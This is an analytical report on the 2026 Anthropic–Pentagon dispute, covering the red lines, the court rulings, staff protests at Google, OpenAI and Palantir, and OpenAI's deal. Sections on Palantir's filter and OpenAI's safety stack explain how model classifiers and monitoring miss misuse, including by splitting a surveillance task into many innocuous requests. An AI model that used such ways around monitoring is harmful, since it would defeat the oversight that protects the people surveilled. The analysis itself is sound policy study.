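On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, turned this demand into general policy. In a memo, he promised "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism" and gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. After that, an exception for Anthropic would have breached Pentagon policy and set a precedent for other suppliers.

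Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei defended his red line on weapons by arguing that Claude was not yet reliable enough to kill without human supervision. He drew the red line on surveillance mainly because Congress had written the law before AI could combine scattered records about millions of people.

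Anthropic says that near the end of the talks, the Pentagon offered to accept the company's terms if Anthropic deleted one phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data". The phrase matters because US agencies can buy some personal data, such as records of where people's phones have been, without a warrant. A model could turn millions of these records into profiles, while a person can read only a few. Anthropic regarded this as the use it most wanted to prevent. Lin's order confirms that the two sides exchanged draft wording but does not mention this offer.

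Pentagon officials described the talks differently. They said they had no intention of conducting mass surveillance or rushing autonomous weapons into use, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*. They mainly objected to a private company dictating how the government could use AI. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said that mass surveillance of Americans "is illegal", the radio station WFMD reported. Both accounts could be true. If the law doesn't treat analyzing purchased data as surveillance, the Pentagon could reject illegal surveillance and still want the phrase removed.

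The Pentagon also feared that Anthropic would interfere at a critical moment. Michael said that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to a red line. Anthropic may have meant to offer flexibility, but a commander would reasonably dislike having to phone a supplier during an operation.

Michael's other, weaker example was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports in the court record identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, and the contractor as Palantir. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that he had no objection to that use of Claude.

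### The ultimatum and the designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would bar it from defence work as a danger to national security. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the government would have little reason to compel the supply of a product it considered dangerous.

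On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then ordered that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He signed the formal designation on 3 March. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government had previously applied this label only to foreign companies.

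On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Lin found this email hard to reconcile with Michael's memo of two days earlier, which described Anthropic as hostile and the risk as unacceptable.

Anthropic estimated that the full set of punitive measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", compared with at most $200 million from its Pentagon agreement. If the measures cost it $2 billion, staff objections alone would justify a refusal only if C in the cost model exceeded $2.2 billion, about fifteen times the expected cost of losing the irreplaceable scientist in the earlier example.

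The estimate is Anthropic's own, and the company had a reason to make the damage look large in court. The government replied that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring. But Lin had suspended most of the measures by then, so the growth is weak evidence of what they would have cost.

### Claude stayed in military use

The armed forces kept access to Claude after the refusal. Hegseth ordered Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months, and the Pentagon's chief information officer gave units 180 days to remove it. During that time, US forces reportedly used Claude in the war with Iran. Officials confirmed only that the military used "advanced AI tools" and said humans made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

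This was consistent with Anthropic's position, since the company had never asked the Pentagon to keep Claude out of war. Neither red line would have helped anyone who objected to military work itself, as the Maven protesters at Google had.

Other parts of the government wanted more from Anthropic. In April the company briefed senior officials on Mythos, a new model with strong hacking abilities, and the National Security Agency and NASA began using it, according to press reports that Lin cites.

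### "We Will Not Be Divided"

The most visible staff action came from other companies. On 26 February employees of Google and OpenAI began signing an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". It urged their leaders to join Anthropic in refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight.

The number of signatures grew quickly. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance* gave an early count of 175 from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI. By about 27 February the total had passed 450, almost 400 of them from Google, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. By 10 March it was nearly 900. Roughly half of the signatories in Engadget's count withheld their names from the public, though the organisers had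 verified that all of them worked at the two companies. The organisers worked for neither company and said they had no ties to any AI company, political party or advocacy group.

Even 900 people were well under 1 per cent of Alphabet's workforce, whereas almost 5 per cent had signed the Maven letter. But the new letter had a different purpose. The Pentagon was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI, and the signatories accused it of trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in". A company that refuses alone loses the contract to a rival and changes little, but the customer has to negotiate if all the capable suppliers refuse.

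Such an agreement is fragile because each company gains by leaving it. Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms that week, although Axios reported that officials did not see its model, Grok, as a full replacement for Claude. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff on 26 February that the company shared Anthropic's red lines but still wanted a deal. OpenAI reached one within hours of Anthropic's talks collapsing.

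More than 100 Google employees who worked on AI wrote separately to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, according to The Decoder. They asked for the same limits on Google's model, Gemini. Dean had already expressed support for Anthropic's position, so he was likely to listen, but he did not control Google's contracts.

### The researchers' court brief

Anthropic sued on 9 March, and within hours more than 30 OpenAI and Google employees, including Dean, filed a brief supporting it. They signed in a personal capacity, but their signatures were awkward for both employers because OpenAI had just taken the work that Anthropic refused and Google was still negotiating for work of its own.

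Nolan quotes the brief's warning that punishing a leading AI company would harm American competitiveness. The employees also argued that the measures would discourage professional debate about the risks of AI among the people who understand the technology best. The brief did not ask the court to endorse the red lines. The employees also filed a brief in Anthropic's other case, before the federal appeals court in Washington, on 13 March, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

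Lin later cited the employees' brief as evidence that the government's actions would deter people from speaking, which Anthropic had to prove to win its free speech claim. The government did not contest that point, so the brief probably didn't change the outcome. But it showed other AI companies that some of their most senior scientists would publicly oppose a customer.

### Whether Anthropic's own staff forced the refusal

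According to some reports, Anthropic's leaders could not have accepted the Pentagon's terms without losing core staff. This is plausible, because Anthropic attracts people who worry about the misuse of AI, and its competitors would hire them immediately. Losing even a few of the researchers behind its next model could have cost it more than the Pentagon agreement was worth.

The evidence that the founders held this position is stronger. The two prohibitions were in Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon from the start, long before the dispute. In January Amodei published an essay that called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies. Anthropic told the court that giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". A company would say that in a lawsuit anyway, but Anthropic had also risked billions of dollars to keep the limits. Lin's account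 of the facts includes no petition or resignation threat by Anthropic's employees.

The absence of a petition doesn't prove that staff had no influence, because people who agree with their employer have no reason to threaten it, and Amodei knew what his staff thought. He probably refused because he believed in the red lines, and his staff's views probably made it harder to back down once the dispute was public. If so, the case is weak evidence that employees can make a reluctant company refuse a government, and better evidence that a company can refuse when its leaders and its hardest-to-replace staff agree.

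### Two courts, two designations

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to challenge the designations in two courts. In California, Lin suspended the measures on 26 March, but three appeals judges in Washington refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in military procurement during a war.

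| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, which Congress passed in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product to deny its function |
| Need for a bad motive | Yes | No |
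| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Anthropic won; the judge also blocked Trump's and Hegseth's wider bans | Anthropic lost, 2–1 |

Lin based her finding of retaliation largely on the government's own words. Hegseth had denounced Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. The Pentagon had accepted the same restrictions for two years without calling them a danger. Lin concluded that it wanted to make a public example of a critic.

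The appeals court reasoned differently. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety, but found that the Pentagon had acted because of the company's refusal, not its advocacy. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) notes that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had made the same distinction earlier that month, arguing that Lin's ruling did not help Anthropic in the second case.

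Lin's view of the motive fits more of the evidence. The refusal explains why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, but not why Trump barred agencies with no military role from using it, or why Hegseth tried to stop contractors from buying it for civilian work. The appeals court was reviewing only the designation under the 2018 law, and the refusal is a more plausible explanation for that narrower measure.

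Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) argues that punishing someone for refusing to be complicit is not automatically punishing speech. Anthropic won in California because it had also argued in public and the government had attacked it for doing so. A company that refused the same terms in private, perhaps to satisfy its staff, might have no free-speech claim.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take it, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panel rulings that had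 favoured the executive.

### Should unelected employees be able to stop a lawful use?

The government's case rested on democratic authority. Voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces under laws that Congress passes. Katsas wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks of a new technology (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Hegseth objected more bluntly to "unelected tech executives".

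The argument applies even more strongly to employees, because an engineer who threatens to resign doesn't answer to anyone, while an executive at least answers to a board. If a few hundred specialists can block a lawful military use, they have a power that other citizens lack. People who approve of that power when the issue is surveillance might object if engineers used it to withhold air-defence software from an ally the engineers disliked.

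Anthropic's supporters reply that a supplier may decline to sell. Lin wrote in March that everyone, including Anthropic, agreed that the Pentagon could stop using Claude and find another vendor (*Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*). Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals judges in May that if the model did not meet the government's needs, the government could simply not buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). On this view, employees who refuse to build something are not vetoing a government decision, because the government can hire another company.

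In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier that takes the business and keeps control over lawful military uses. That describes Anthropic's position fairly well, since it wanted to sell Claude with conditions. But suppliers often attach conditions to what they sell, and the Pentagon had agreed to Anthropic's.

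A company's right to decline a sale is a weaker justification for refusing when the government has no other supplier. Claude was the first model in the military's most sensitive systems, and the open letter was meant to get all the leading suppliers to refuse together. If it had succeeded, their joint refusal would have been close to a veto. The government could still have lawfully invoked the Defense Production Act, although it is uncertain whether the act could force a company to remove a model's safeguards.

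Another reply is that the law lags behind the technology. Congress can hardly have approved the mass analysis of purchased data if it never considered that a machine could do it. The obvious answer is that Congress should then change the law, which a company has no authority to do. But a supplier that declines to help in the meantime doesn't change the law; it leaves the government able to do what it could before the product existed.

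The last reply is that under "all lawful use" terms, the Pentagon's own lawyers normally decide what is lawful, often in secret. A supplier that cannot see how its model is used has no facts with which to challenge them. For autonomous weapons, the main US restriction is a Pentagon directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite. The terms therefore let the Pentagon change part of the limit by itself, much as the Israeli government's reading prevailed under Google's Nimbus contract. Courts and Congress can intervene, but usually only after somebody has discovered the use.

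Together, the replies make a much stronger case for openly refusing before a sale than for keeping control afterwards. An elected government has good reason to object if a company can switch off a weapon in the middle of a battle because its engineers disapprove, but much less reason if the company states its conditions in advance and offers to leave.

### When influence over a model counts as a risk

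The appeals court majority nevertheless held that Anthropic's influence over Claude was enough to make it a security risk. The 2018 law covers the danger that any person may manipulate a product to deny its function. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and the court noted that such restrictions had more than once stopped government users from getting what they asked for. Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

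Anthropic answered that it has no remote switch. Lin had already found, on undisputed evidence, that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon installs it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The majority replied that the Pentagon will need newer versions, and that Anthropic shapes each of them in training. Katsas wrote that the military "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) also quotes his fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation.

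Testing does not fully remove that fear. Suppose a model wrongly refuses one request in 10,000. If testers try 1,000 independent requests, they have about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no refusals (0.9999 to the power of 1,000). They would usually approve the model, and a soldier might be the first to discover the fault.

But the majority's reading could cover any leading developer. All of them train their models to refuse some requests, and the government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. That would leave the defence secretary to choose which companies to designate. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. She thought Congress had meant deceptive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions.

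The ruling makes the most effective safeguards the riskiest for a company that wants to honour its staff's objections. On a classified network, the supplier normally cannot see what users do, so a model trained to refuse a task may be the only safeguard that works without the customer's cooperation. Such a model is also the clearest example of what the majority called manipulation. If the ruling stands, companies will have a reason to prefer a review board with no power or a clause that merely repeats existing law, since either would calm some employees without giving the Pentagon anything to complain about.

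The Pentagon had counted one executive's question about one operation as a reason to doubt Anthropic. An official who reasons that way could also treat a staff petition, or an engineer's awkward question to a contractor, as a sign that the company might not deliver. Companies that want military work would then have reason to discourage such questions, and their employees would find it harder to learn how the armed forces use what they build.

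## Palantir's civil liberties team and the filter it offered AI companies

Before the dispute, the Pentagon had used Claude mainly through software from Palantir, the company that gained the most when Google left Project Maven. In a memo that leaked in March 2026, Dario Amodei wrote that Palantir had offered Anthropic and OpenAI a filter to block certain uses of their models, because it assumed their real problem was unhappy employees. No other case from these years includes such an explicit allegation that a company designed a safeguard to placate staff. Some of Palantir's own employees objected to its work for US immigration enforcement.

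### The memo and its author

Amodei sent the memo to more than 2,000 employees on 27 February, within hours of President Trump's order against Anthropic and the announcement of OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon. The news site The Information published it on 4 March. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*, Amodei wrote that Palantir had offered Anthropic and OpenAI a classifier, a separate program that labels requests or outputs as allowed or blocked. He said Palantir thought the companies needed to give their staff "something that placates them or makes what is happening invisible to them".

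The charge about invisibility is more serious, because a filter that placates staff may still block something, while employees who can't see how a customer uses their work have nothing specific to object to.

Amodei accused OpenAI of the same priorities, writing that it had accepted the Pentagon's terms mainly because it "cared about placating employees", while Anthropic "actually cared about preventing abuses" (Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls OpenAI's Messaging Around Military Deal*).

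Amodei's account calls for caution because he runs a competitor of OpenAI and was writing to his own staff on a very bad day for their company. Telling them that Anthropic had principles while OpenAI was putting on a show was also a way to keep them from leaving. He wrote that his main concern was to stop OpenAI's version of events from persuading OpenAI's employees, whom he called "sort of a gullible bunch". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*, reports that the remark annoyed people who had sympathised with Anthropic, since many OpenAI employees had signed letters supporting Anthropic's red lines.

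On 5 March Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, apologised for the memo's tone. He said it was out of date and did not reflect his "careful or considered views". He did not withdraw any particular claim, including the one about Palantir.

Amodei was in a position to know what Palantir had offered Anthropic. But the words about placating employees are his paraphrase of what he thought Palantir assumed, and nobody has published the offer or a description of the classifier. A person with knowledge of OpenAI's plans said OpenAI was not working with Palantir on Pentagon business. Palantir may still have made an offer that OpenAI turned down, but its filter may not be part of the safeguards in OpenAI's own agreement.

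### What Palantir has said

Palantir does not seem to have answered the claim directly. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, said that week that he had been "heavily involved" in questions of what the military could deploy and where (Gioino, 2026, *Palantir CEO’s rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company*). Palantir had a large stake in a compromise, because without Claude it would have to rebuild parts of its platform around other models mid-contract.

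A week later, Karp told Mathews that he had spoken to everyone involved but would not describe the conversations (*Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was ‘never a sense’ AI products*, 2026). He insisted that the Pentagon had no plans to use the models inside the United States. He said he would welcome limits on domestic agencies, which technology companies could agree on among themselves, but that the Pentagon should have "wide license".

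Karp's position makes Amodei's account more plausible and less sinister. Someone who is sure that the Pentagon will never use a model against Americans might offer a filter in good faith and still think of it mainly as a way to reassure a worried supplier.

### What a filter can and cannot see

Amodei's technical objection applies whatever Palantir's motives were. He wrote that safeguards of this kind have some effect, but that in military use they are "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater". A model cannot determine whether a person will approve a strike, whether the data it receives describe Americans or foreigners, or whether those people consented to its collection. He added that users can often get around a model's refusals.

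The filter cannot detect whether a human reviews a model's answer before it reaches a weapon, because it does not examine what happens after the model responds. If an officer asks a model to find the vehicles in a drone image and rank them by threat, the request and the answer are the same whether a human team then reviews the list or other software passes it straight to a weapon.

Surveillance raises the same problem. Suppose an analyst supplies two tables, one listing phones with times and places, the other linking phones to names, and asks which people were repeatedly in the same place at the same time. The request could come from either of two hypothetical investigations:

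| | Lawful foreign investigation | Domestic dragnet | Does the request show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Find people who met repeatedly | Find people who met repeatedly | Yes |
| People in the data | A suspected foreign agent and possible contacts | Everyone who attended protests in an American city | Sometimes |
| Origin of the records | An intelligence operation abroad | A commercial data broker | Only if somebody has labelled them |
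| Next step | An analyst checks each name | The agency puts every name on a watch list | No |

A good classifier might detect that the phones were in Ohio, but counter-intelligence officers may lawfully look for a foreign agent there. The number of rows is another clue, though foreign intelligence also involves very large data sets.

Even a filter with access to all the facts would need a rule for deciding which uses to block. The day before the memo, Amodei (2026) had noted in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the government can lawfully buy such records. A filter that blocked only illegal uses could therefore let the dragnet through.

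Amodei reported no measurements, so his percentages are a guess. One way to interpret them is to let *v* be the share of prohibited requests that can be recognised from their content, and *c* the share of those that the classifier catches. The filter then stops *v* × *c* of the misuse without disrupting lawful work. If *v* is 25 per cent and *c* is 80 per cent, it stops 20 per cent of the misuse.

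The other 75 per cent of prohibited requests look just like lawful ones, so the filter can't block any fraction of them without blocking the same fraction of the lawful requests they resemble. To raise the share of all prohibited requests it blocks from 20 to 60 per cent, it would have to refuse 53 per cent of those lawful requests (0.4 ÷ 0.75). No army would accept that, and the appeals court in Washington later counted much rarer refusals against Anthropic.

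### The case for having one anyway

Stopping a fifth of the misuse is still useful, particularly if the filter costs little. Many people who misuse a system are careless or don't realise that they are breaking a rule. Even a simple classifier will catch a junior official who openly states a forbidden purpose, and the refusal may prompt the official to ask a lawyer.

A filter can also record what it blocked, and an inspector or a court could later use that record to establish who asked for what. A contract clause or a promise provides no such record. Palantir relies heavily on this argument for its own products, whose logs of user activity it calls "indelible". EFF replies that logs protect people only if somebody reads them and then changes the software, the access or the contract.

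Filters can be combined with other limits. OpenAI, for example, restricts classified use of its models to cloud networks, which are easier to cut off than equipment in the field, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*. Two independent safeguards that each stop 20 per cent of misuse would together stop 36 per cent (1 − 0.8 × 0.8). But two safeguards that lack the same information are not independent, so the second may add almost nothing.

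Palantir might be able to build a better filter than Amodei acknowledged. His argument concerns what a model can infer from a request, but Palantir's software also connects the model to the customer's data. As Karp told Mathews, "It's our stack that runs the LLMs." In principle, a filter in that software could check who is asking and which database the records came from. If the labels identifying the user and the database were reliable, the filter could distinguish the two investigations in the table. But those labels would normally come from the agency the filter is supposed to restrain, and whoever controls the filter's settings could relax them. Without a published test, outsiders cannot tell whether Palantir's classifier would have mostly reduced risk or mostly reassured people.

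### Palantir's first objectors

Palantir had dealt with objections from its own staff for years. Early in its history it set up a Privacy and Civil Liberties team of engineers, lawyers, philosophers and social scientists. The team builds privacy protections into the products and helped create an ethics hotline for employees.

The objections to immigration work began in Trump's first term. *The war inside Palantir* (Dwoskin and MacMillan, 2019) reports that in 2018 more than 200 employees signed a letter to Karp about Palantir's contracts with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). In August 2019 more than 60 employees reportedly signed a petition that asked Palantir to give its profits from ICE to charity (TriplePundit). The second demand was much milder, since Palantir could have met it and kept doing the work.

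Palantir kept the contracts and defended them by saying that it served ICE's investigators, who deal with crimes such as drug smuggling and trafficking, and not Enforcement and Removal Operations, the division that carries out deportations. A Palantir manager made this argument in *Controversial Startup Palantir Denies Assisting ICE With Family Separations* (Pressman, 2019). The following year Courtney Bowman, the head of the civil liberties team, told Amnesty International that Palantir had made this distinction because it shared Amnesty's concern about serious human rights violations.

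The line restricted what Palantir sold, but it did not fully separate the investigators' work from raids on undocumented immigrants. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Palantir shifted course to play key role in ICE deportations* (2025), a reprint of a Washington Post investigation, found at least some overlap between the two.

### The line disappears

In April 2025 ICE gave Palantir $30 million, without competitive bidding, to build ImmigrationOS, a system for choosing whom to arrest, speeding up deportations and tracking who leaves the country voluntarily. Palantir told staff that it would now support the deportation division too, citing a shift in the national conversation about immigration. A more practical reason was that Trump had ordered ICE's investigators to put immigration enforcement first, which left little difference between their work and the deportation division's.

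Palantir explained the project to staff, but apparently after the work had started. Akash Jain, a senior executive, wrote on the company's Slack that Palantir had spent the previous few weeks building prototypes with ICE (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Palantir Is Profiting from Trump’s Ravenous Appetite for Deportations*). The company described the project as a prototype and left open whether a longer engagement would follow. ICE renewed it in September, bringing its value to about $60 million.

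Palantir argued on an internal wiki page that its work with ICE was ethical because its software could make enforcement more accountable and help the agency treat immigrants fairly. After 404 Media published the page in *This Is Palantir's Justification for Building ICE's Master Database*, a Palantir spokeswoman said she regretted the leak but hoped it showed how carefully the company considers sensitive work. Few companies write down their reasons in such detail, but the page was a defense of a decision that management had already made.

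Some employees resigned. One was Brianna Katherine Martin, a strategist, who said in May 2025 that she had once admired how openly Palantir weighed its responsibilities. That month, 13 former employees, including one from the civil liberties team, condemned the company's work for the Trump administration in a public letter (NPR's *Former Palantir workers condemn company's work with Trump administration* (2025)).

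### After the killings in Minneapolis

In January 2026, federal agents killed Renée Good and Alex Pretti in Minneapolis during an immigration crackdown. A Border Patrol officer fatally shot Pretti, a nurse, according to *Palantir/ICE connections draw fire as questions raised about tool tracking Medicaid data* (Bove, 2026). Palantir says it does not currently work for the Border Patrol's parent agency, and EFF accepts this. But Palantir employees wanted to know what their software was doing for ICE, and WIRED obtained their Slack messages.

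"We need an understanding of our involvement here," one employee wrote. Another asked whether Palantir could put any pressure on ICE. Critical messages drew dozens of approving reactions, according to Futurism, a technology site that summarised WIRED's report. Palantir had told staff so little over the previous year that they were relying on the news to learn what it did for ICE.

That month they could have read about ELITE, a Palantir tool that shows ICE possible deportation targets on a map, with a file on each person and a score for how reliable the address is. Palantir told EFF that ICE uses ELITE to find particular people, such as those with final deportation orders. Sworn testimony in Oregon described a broader use, in which agents consulted the tool to decide where to carry out sweeps. A leaked user guide explained how operators could turn off the tool's filters and display every target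 in a data set. The filters illustrate why it matters who can turn such controls off, although they narrow a search and are not safeguards on an AI model.

The civil liberties team responded to the Slack messages by updating the wiki. The team acknowledged reports of racial profiling and a risk to Palantir's reputation, but said that the technology was reducing risks and that ICE remained committed to avoiding the unlawful detention of citizens. When employees asked whether ICE could go beyond the agreed uses, an executive said that Palantir does not police every use of its platform. He denied that the company had built a database of protesters, as one ICE agent had seemed to suggest.

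Employees heard a franker answer in February, when two team leads from the civil liberties group held a question-and-answer session without telling Bowman. WIRED obtained a recording. Techdirt's *Palantir Workers Are Finally Noticing The Skulls On Their Caps*, a hostile commentary that quotes WIRED at length, reports that colleagues asked whether ICE agents could delete the logs or build harmful procedures on their own. An employee who had worked on the ICE contract replied that "a sufficiently malicious customer" was "basically impossible to prevent at the moment", and that Palantir could only use its records to prove what had happened and then take legal action.

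This is close to what Amodei wrote about filters a few weeks later, and it came from someone with no competitor to attack. It also differs a good deal from the official wiki page, which relied on staff trusting ICE's intentions. Staff at the unofficial session heard what would happen if that trust was misplaced.

The questions continued after a missile struck an Iranian elementary school on 28 February, when an employee asked whether Palantir had been involved. Staff told WIRED that managers now met such questions with "philosophical soliloquies and redirection" (Nusca, 2026, *Palantir staff reportedly question company’s commitment to civil liberties*). Tangermann reports in *Palantir’s Employees Are in Crisis* that Palantir also began deleting messages in at least one Slack channel after seven days. The company may have wanted to stop leaks, but the deletions also make it harder for employees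 to check what colleagues asked and how managers answered. Current and former staff are bound by non-disparagement agreements similar to those OpenAI abandoned in 2024. A spokesperson told WIRED that Palantir prides itself on "fierce internal dialogue".

### Has the team changed or stopped a contract?

The best evidence that the civil liberties team has limited what Palantir sells is the company's old refusal to work with ICE's deportation division. Bowman gave a human rights reason for the refusal, which kept Palantir out of a line of business for several years. But it is unclear whether her team, the petitioners or Karp was responsible, and Palantir dropped the restriction when the government wanted more.

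Karp has also said he "pulled things" that he believed customers were using in breach of Palantir's code of conduct. He gave no public example that outsiders could check. EFF did not get one either when it asked Palantir what it had changed after reports of misuse by ICE. Confidentiality may explain some of this silence, and a team that persuades executives not to bid for a contract leaves little evidence of it. The team's work on access controls and logs may also reduce risk, even if it never stops a sale.

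On ICE, however, the available evidence points to very little influence. In the February session, an employee said that Karp "really wants to do this" and that attempts to redirect him had been "largely unsuccessful". The $60 million from ImmigrationOS can hardly explain his determination, since it is only about 2 per cent of Palantir's 2024 revenue. His own convictions probably matter more, along with the risk of offending a government that buys much else from the company.

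Palantir has also described its own role narrowly, writing to Amnesty International in July 2025 that it was "not an oversight authority" entrusted with questioning the executive branch. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that some employees were nevertheless discussing whether Palantir should end the ICE contract if the agency used the software illegally. The newspaper could not establish whether any senior executive had joined the discussion.

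## OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

On 27 February 2026, hours after the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic collapsed, OpenAI agreed to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified networks. It accepted the "all lawful use" terms that Anthropic had refused, but announced the same two red lines as Anthropic, on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and added a third against high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the next day, OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's.

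It was not obvious why the Pentagon would accept limits from OpenAI while punishing Anthropic for insisting on much the same ones. OpenAI explained that it relied on four layers of protection, not mainly on contract terms: cloud-only deployment, a safety stack under its own control, cleared OpenAI staff "in the loop", and the contract. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company published only part of the contract, saying government rules barred it from releasing the rest.

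### What Altman told staff before the deal

Emil Michael, who was also negotiating with Anthropic, called Sam Altman on 25 February, and the two sides drafted a rough framework within a day. Understanding AI's *The Pentagon’s bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained* cites the New York Times for this account. Altman described the emerging agreement to employees on the afternoon of 27 February, a few hours before he announced it.

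*OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026) describes a staff meeting, based on a source who was there and a written summary. Altman told staff that OpenAI would build its own safety stack, and that if a model refused a task, the government would not force OpenAI to make it comply. The models would run only in the cloud, and the government was willing to name OpenAI's red lines in the contract.

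Staff also heard that foreign surveillance had been the hardest part of the deal for OpenAI's leaders, who seemed to accept it because security officers say they "can't do their jobs" without it. OpenAI's red line on surveillance, like Anthropic's, protects only Americans.

### Cloud-only deployment

Under the agreement, OpenAI's models run in data centres and not on "edge" devices such as drones and aircraft. The company argues that this rules out fully autonomous weapons because they would need the model on board. A drone that loses its radio link cannot reach a data centre, so the restriction does keep OpenAI's models out of weapons that must work without a connection.

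A model in a data centre could still choose targets for simpler software on the drone to attack. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Claude was proposing targets in the Iran campaign from within Palantir's Maven platform, which did not require Claude to be on a weapon.

OpenAI also gave up little by keeping its models off drones. Understanding AI judged in March that the leading models needed too much computing power to run on one and were poor at real-time targeting. The military can use other software for targeting.

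Cloud-only deployment does nothing to prevent mass surveillance, because anyone analysing millions of records would do so in a data centre. In its own answers, OpenAI lists the cloud restriction among the reasons its models cannot power autonomous weapons, but not among the reasons they cannot be used to spy on Americans.

OpenAI can check this layer fairly easily, since it should know whether it has handed over a copy of a model, but outsiders have to rely on what OpenAI tells them.

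### The safety stack

The second layer is the safety stack, OpenAI's name for the trained refusals, classifiers and monitoring around a model. OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over the stack, can update the classifiers, and can "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. If so, it has an advantage over Anthropic, which couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude or alter a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The stack could also stop a use before it happens, whereas a contract mostly gives OpenAI grounds to complain afterwards. Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, thinks the stack may be the most meaningful protection in the agreement.

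Like the filter that Palantir reportedly offered, the classifiers can miss a forbidden request that looks just like a lawful one. Understanding AI points out that an agency could also divide a surveillance programme among many copies of a model. If it wanted profiles of five million people, it could send a separate request for each, and each copy would receive an ordinary question about one person. OpenAI could still notice five million similar requests if its staff could read the logs of a classified system and were allowed to act on them.

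The published text does not establish either condition. The contract document of 27 February has a section headed "System Oversight" that may do so, but the government blacked out the whole section in the released copy, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The Intercept found no such section in the documents it received for Google and xAI, but that comparison is weak because the government had not yet released those companies' contracts for classified networks.

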